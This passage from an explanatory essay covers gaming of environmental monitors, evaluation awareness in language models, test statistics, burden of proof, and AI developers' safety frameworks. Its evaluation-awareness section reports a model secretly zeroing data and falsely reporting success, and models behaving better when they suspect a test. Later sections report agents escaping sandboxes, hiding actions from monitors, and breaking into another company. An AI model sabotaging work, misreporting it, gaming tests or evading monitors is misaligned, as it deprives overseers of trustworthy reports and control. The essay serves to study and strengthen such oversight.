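Local governments may have contributed to the gap by issuing air quality alerts, which ask people to drive less and save energy. An alert was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. That difference accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 alerts, too few to explain much of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at about 60% of capacity and so might be able to move production to another day. But Zou did not observe any factory doing so. The satellite measures the whole column of air at one moment, while a monitor samples air near the ground for 24 hours. The 1.6% is therefore not an exact measure of the error in official readings.

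### Monitors that go offline around pollution alerts

A local agency can also get a cleaner record by not measuring on days when pollution is high. State and local agencies run the monitors used to determine whether their own counties meet federal limits. A monitor can usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, and regulators normally ignore the missing days.

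Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, began with a monitor on a firehouse in Jersey City that recorded nothing for 13 days in September 2013. During the outage, officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge and caused a huge traffic jam. The EPA blamed an equipment fault. The outage began three days before the lane closures, which weakens the timing as evidence of a deliberate shutdown.

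The monitor's longer record is more suspicious. Mu and colleagues examined 21 pollution alerts from 2007 to 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days, but that share fell by about 10 percentage points in the week around an alert and by 29 points on the day of the alert and the day before. When they assigned the alerts to random dates, only 1.4% of the trials produced a weekly change as large.

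They then applied the same test to 1,359 monitors and flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. Chance alone would flag about 68 at their 5% threshold. The excess is too large to be due to chance, but any one flagged monitor could easily be a false alarm. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors, and the test flagged 23 of 86 in the Phoenix area. Monitors in counties that violated a federal limit were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged. These counties may also have issued more alerts, which would make the same behaviour easier to detect.

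EPA officials suggested to the researchers that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. Bad weather could also explain the missing data, but models using weather data could not predict which days would be missing. Pollution is also unlikely to have overwhelmed the equipment, because approved fine-particle monitors can measure daily levels of at least 200 µg/m³, and more than 99% of daily readings were below 100 µg/m³.

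An agency's motive matters when deciding whether to punish it, but the record is biased whatever the motive. Mu and colleagues estimated the missing fine-particle readings from other data. At the flagged monitors, missing days had more very high values than recorded days, while at the other monitors the two sets of days looked similar.

### Evaluation awareness in language models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by counting the runs in which the model's output mentions that the situation may be a test.

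Lynch and colleagues did this for 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory, with 20 runs each. The model played a research agent whose managers had decided to go ahead with an experiment despite its objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 runs that it might be in a test, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5. No model from another company did so in more than 2.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it replaced data essential to the experiment with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. It sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. The 95% intervals for those shares are 28% to 85% and 16% to 84%, so the comparison cannot show whether suspicion made sabotage more or less likely. Even a clear difference would not have proved that suspicion caused the sabotage, since some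 other detail of a run could have prompted both.

To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, a researcher has to change that belief and keep the scenario the same. Schoen and colleagues (2025), who also ran the misgrading tests on o4-mini, did this by altering models' written reasoning to push them towards or away from concluding that they were being tested. Covert misbehaviour became less common when the reasoning pointed to a test and more common when it pointed away from one. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement they saw after safety training came from models recognising the tests.

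This is causal evidence that r can be below 1 for language models, at least in these kinds of test. The size of the effect is less certain. A sentence about being tested may also remind a model of the rules, so inserting one could change its behaviour more than a suspicion the model formed itself would.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so counting such remarks can miss cases. Ten of the models that Lynch and colleagues tested showed no secret sabotage in 20 runs each, which is consistent with a sabotage rate of up to 14% in this scenario. If a model had silently recognised half the runs as tests and behaved better in those, the upper bound would rise to 26%.

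### What the remedies leave open

Unannounced tests are effective against people who plan around a known schedule. Zou considered random monitoring days, but filter-based particle monitors need staff to collect the samples and a laboratory to analyse them, so short notice is difficult. A secret schedule drawn up at the start of the year could leak to polluters through local governments. Testing more often may be easier. At sites monitored every third day, the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3% and indistinguishable from zero, although a gap did appear at those far from a daily monitor. Daily monitoring costs roughly twice as much as monitoring every sixth day.

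Simply running the emissions tests unannounced would not have exposed Volkswagen's software, because it responded to how the car was running, not to the date. A developer who mixes test queries into a language model's ordinary traffic has the same problem if the wording distinguishes them from real queries.

Measuring a system in use avoids the need to disguise a test. ICCT (2014) combined results from 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, and European officials were already planning to add road tests to the approval process. After the Volkswagen case, EPA added checks designed to look for similar software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). A few road trips can reveal a car that exceeds the emissions limit most of the time, as the Volkswagens did, but not a failure that occurs once in a million trips. Measurement in use may also detect a severe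 failure only after the failure has caused harm.

The people who take the measurements also need to be independent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines Chinese cities where outside firms ran the air monitors. After a firm won other contracts from the city it monitored, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite measurements did not change.

Realistic test settings reduce the share of tests that a system recognises as tests. In the worked example, lowering that share from 95% to 50% would raise the number of informative tests from 150 to 1,500 without extra runs. One way to make tests realistic is to replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that models suspected a test about as often in replayed conversations as in actual use. But ordinary conversations rarely contain the circumstances that lead to a severe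 failure, and writing them in may make the conversation recognisable as a test again.

Examining a system's internal workings can reveal differences between its behaviour in tests and in ordinary use that tests alone would miss. An engineer with access to a car's software can look for code that changes the emission controls during a test. A language model normally has no separate piece of code for this, so researchers look for patterns of internal activity that occur when the model recognises a test. They can then suppress such a pattern and run the test again. If failures become more common, the model may have failed less often before because it recognised the test, or the suppression may have damaged it in some other way. If nothing changes, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern.

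## How much evidence regulators, courts and developers require

A regulator can fully accept a test result and still not know whether to approve the system. The result puts an upper bound on the system's failure rate, but the decision also depends on how often people will use the system, how much harm a failure would do, what people would lose by waiting, and who has the burden of proof.

### What 30,000 clean tests permit

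Suppose a system passes 30,000 independent, representative tests without a failure. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in 10,000. The next table shows what would happen if a system with exactly that failure rate were used in a small pilot and in a large public service. In this example, a minor failure costs a customer $20, and an irreversible one kills someone.

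| | 1,000 uses | 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | practically 100% |
| Expected cost if failures are minor | $2 | $200,000 |
| Expected cost if failures are irreversible | 0.1 deaths | 10,000 deaths |

For the minor harm, the tests are probably good enough at either scale. The expected loss is at most a fifth of a cent per use, so the service is worth running if each use is worth more than that.

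For the irreversible harm, the evidence required depends on what the system is for. A risk of up to one death per 10,000 uses is unacceptable for a system that recommends restaurants, even in the pilot. At the same risk, a system that guides an emergency treatment that saves one patient in 100 would save about ten people per 1,000 uses and cause at most 0.1 deaths on average.

The number of uses matters more when a single occurrence would be disastrous, such as the release of a disease that spreads worldwide. Keeping the chance of that below 1% over 100 million uses would require a failure rate below one in 10 billion, and showing this would take 30 billion tests without a failure.

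The true rate may be far below the limit. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 tests, and one that fails once in 10 billion is practically certain to pass. The tests therefore hardly distinguish the two systems, even though the first would fail about 1,000 times in 100 million uses and the second would probably not fail at all.

### The burden of proof and the cost of delay

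Whether a system that has passed 30,000 tests without a failure can be sold depends on who has the burden of proof. If a regulator has to show that the system is dangerous before blocking it, the system goes on sale, because the tests contain no failure to point to. If the developer has to show that 100 million uses would produce less than one expected failure, the system stays off the market, because the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure.

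US law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer in some cases and on the government in others. A pesticide manufacturer must show that a product does not pose an unreasonable risk before selling it. For workplace chemicals, the burden is on the government. In the 1980 benzene case, a plurality of the Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency had to find a significant risk before tightening a limit. The plurality suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance might be. Four years earlier, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, the D.C. Circuit had let EPA restrict lead in petrol on evidence that suggested harm without proving it, because the statute was meant to prevent harm.

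A burden of proof can also be expressed as a probability. Let q be the probability that the system is dangerous, H the net harm of releasing a dangerous system, and B the benefit lost by blocking a safe one. Release is better on average if

q < B/(B + H)

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the regulator should block the system whenever q is above 1%. Civil courts ordinarily ask whether a claim is "more likely than not" to be true, a threshold of 50%, which treats a wrong ruling for either side as equally bad.

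Delay is worth its cost only if the extra time could change the decision. Suppose that after the 30,000 tests an assessor sees a 5% chance that the system kills one user in 100,000 and a 95% chance that it never kills anyone. Releasing it now for 100 million uses means

0.05 × 1,000 = 50 expected deaths

A month's delay allows 300,000 more tests. A dangerous system has a 5% chance of passing them all, so releasing the system only if it passes reduces the expected deaths to 2.5. The delay is worthwhile if going a month without the system would cause fewer than about 47 deaths.

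An assessor who started at 0.1% instead of 5% would expect the same delay to save about one life. Both starting figures are compatible with the 30,000 clean tests, so two assessors who accept the same test results can disagree about release.

A pilot of 1,000 uses limits the expected deaths to 0.01 even if the system is dangerous. But it has only a 1% chance of revealing the danger, so a pilot without deaths gives almost no reason to expand to 100 million uses.

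### Worst cases under the National Environmental Policy Act

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it does not stop an agency from approving a harmful project. Legal disputes under NEPA over rare disasters have therefore been about what an agency has to investigate and put in writing.

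In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued rules for all federal agencies. If an agency lacked information that mattered to its decision, could not reasonably obtain it and still wanted to proceed, it had to analyse the worst case and indicate how probable it was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this requirement to a planned oil port in Galveston Bay. It held that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo, however unlikely the Corps thought that was.

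The council replaced the rule in 1986. Agencies now had to say what information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely effects by generally accepted methods. Low-probability catastrophes still counted as foreseeable, but only if the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on pure conjecture.

The two rules would probably treat the 30,000 clean tests differently. The 1978 rule would have required an agency to describe a service that killed 10,000 people. The 1986 rule would have required this only if there were positive evidence of that danger, such as a known mechanism or a fatal failure in a similar system. The upper bound alone would not have been enough, because it shows only that the tests cannot exclude such a service.

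The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State, and the state's game department warned that a mule deer herd could shrink by more than half. An appeals court had ordered a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that NEPA had never required one and that the council was entitled to change its rule. It accepted the council's concern about "overemphasizing highly speculative harms".

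In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality rescinded all its rules under the National Environmental Policy Act, including the text on low-probability catastrophes. Agencies now follow the statute and their own procedures. Congress amended the statute in 2023 to refer to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it does not specify whether an improbable catastrophe qualifies. An agency may still analyse one, but no government-wide rule requires it to.

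In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025), the Supreme Court made agencies' environmental reviews harder to challenge. The case was about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Court held that the agency did not have to assess the oil wells and refineries at either end, and that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about how broad and detailed its review should be. That reasoning gives agencies more freedom to leave out rare accidents, although the ruling was not about them. An opponent now has to show that leaving one out was unreasonable. The best evidence would be that the agency knew of a documented way the accident could happen and ignored it.

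### Arguments about compulsory worst-case analysis

Supporters of requiring agencies to discuss the worst case argue that, without this duty, an agency can benefit from its own ignorance. Before Robinson and colleagues drove through Louisiana's industrial corridor, nobody had published measurements of ethylene oxide there. If an agency only has to discuss what existing evidence supports, it has little reason to pay for such measurements. A worst case also helps with planning. A port, for example, needs to know how large a spill could be before deciding how much clean-up equipment to buy.

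Opponents reply that there is always a worse case. After an agency has analysed the loss of one tanker, a critic can ask about two tankers in a hurricane, and can sue if the agency declines. Staff then spend their time on the least likely events, and readers may mistake the worst case for a prediction. The 1978 rule was meant to prevent this by requiring agencies to give some indication of the worst case's probability. But this requirement applied only when important information was missing, and agencies often needed that information to estimate the probability.

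A regulator can avoid an endless escalation of worst cases by specifying the bad conditions in advance, as the EPA does when it assesses wastewater at a river's low flow. A factory and its critics then argue about a defined case. This works well if engineers understand how the harm would occur. It is harder for an AI agent, which may fail in ways nobody has thought to specify.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

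AI developers have mostly set their own standards of proof. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies include conditions for halting development or release if safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create entirely new routes, also requires safeguards during development.

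OpenAI has applied these levels before it had proof. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. By December it was planning as if new models could pose a high risk, according to *OpenAI*, a brief report from Bloomberg Government (Coulton, 2025). In August 2026 it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

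Under this kind of classification, the developer treats the model as dangerous until tests rule the danger out, which small tests can rarely do. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes an outside evaluation in which the model solved none of the seven hardest hacking challenges. If each challenge counts as one independent trial, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold based on other evidence, including the model's discovery of previously unknown software flaws during testing.

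Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller experiments had provided more evidence of acceptable behaviour. Extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

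OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof for individual alarms. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity that caused it. Under the opposite default, work would continue until someone confirmed the problem.

A precautionary classification determines which safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI still decides whether those safeguards are good enough. OpenAI would need tests that would very likely have revealed the ability, if it existed, before lowering the classification. Anyone who wanted to keep a High model off the market would need to show that its safeguards fail.

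### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an overall judgement of four catastrophic risks and the reasoning behind it. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by Anthropic's models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For new kinds of these weapons, it gives "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

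The ratings have no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million. For the most severe harms, that difference could change the decision. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its own models add to what other companies already create and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. The small risk that each of ten companies adds can look acceptable even when their combined risk does not.

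Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applies this approach to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited group of customers in April. The update assesses how likely the model is to attempt sabotage and how likely an attempt is to get past monitoring and security. It concludes that the risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models.

The two assessments are not fully independent, because a model that can hide its intentions from auditors is probably also better at evading monitors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model attempts sabotage, and monitoring stops nine attempts in ten. The chance of successful sabotage is then 0.1%. If the model is better at evading monitors and they stop only half of its attempts, the chance is 0.5%. Anthropic also uses tests of the model's ability to act covertly in both assessments, so one mistake in those tests could make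 both too optimistic.

Anthropic draws part of its evidence from earlier models. It argues that if any of them had been steadily pursuing dangerous goals, their heavy use would have revealed some sign of it, and that similar training will probably produce a similar result. It gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the model's abilities improved more than in previous releases. It also accepts that a model could behave well for months to avoid being caught, but considers this very unlikely for earlier models, which had limited ability to conceal things.

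Anthropic carries the burden of proof here and also judges whether it has met that burden. By its own reasoning, the assessment should become less favourable if a model showed consistent hidden goals or became good at concealing its reasoning. The update also reports errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic thinks these errors pose no significant risk with this model, but says the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

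The February report says that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because low risks allow the company to remain in a position to do beneficial things. This is a legitimate kind of argument, and the formula for q above has the same structure. But the company estimates both the risk and the value of its own continued success, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

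### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes it as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A good safety case has to explain how the evidence supports the claim. With the 30,000 clean tests, the developer would have to explain why the tests represent real use, why the checker would have noticed a failure, and why a failure rate of one in 10,000 is low enough.

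OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it hard to assess AI as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a safety review before each step from research to internal use to public release.

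OpenAI's training safety guidelines require the training team to argue for permission to proceed. 卜 reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

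Unlike the risk ratings, these rules specify evidence that would change the decision, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards and that monitors could detect reasoning about doing so. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

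Outside checks have already found problems. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, after a pause that began when a research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Three weeks later, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research disclosed further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

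### The EU code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires developers to define in advance the level of risk they would accept, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable.

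Under the code, evaluators should bring out a model's full abilities, using at least as much skill and effort as a likely attacker would. They should also look for unexpected behaviour in open-ended tests and be able to show that their results are valid and reproducible. The developer must bring in independent evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

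The developer bears the burden of proof, and European officials can question its reasoning. If later evidence shows that the risk has become unacceptable, the developer is supposed to restrict or withdraw the model. But the code does not set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of tests, so two developers whose models pass the same 30,000 tests could reach different conclusions about release if they have chosen different limits. A developer's own rules may also treat released and internal models differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's EU risk process to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, and then only for risks from models that get around oversight.

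### Too much caution or too little

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because delay and regulation carry risks too. If a medical system would save 100 lives a month, delaying it for a year to investigate a remote danger would result in 1,200 preventable deaths. Those deaths are less visible than deaths the system causes, so a regulator who fears blame will tend to wait too long. Caution can also keep developers from learning how a system fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and that the company used those failures to build better tests.

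Defenders of precaution answer that it can be reserved for irreversible or catastrophic harm, and Sunstein himself accepts a version of this. The internal trial also supports something narrower than immediate release. OpenAI learned from it with only a few users, and it could pause their access, which it did.

Critics of permissive thresholds argue that waiting for proof of danger means waiting for someone to be harmed. A set of 30,000 tests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, but the failure will still occur in use. They also object that developers choose the threshold, run the tests and profit from release. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a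 loss of control.

Developers can reply that their own tests do stop releases. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will act on failures it can see, but weaker evidence about what it would do with a model that passed every test and might still fail once in 100,000 uses.

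Competition makes that case harder, because a cautious developer bears the losses from delay while a rival may not. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published for its own models.
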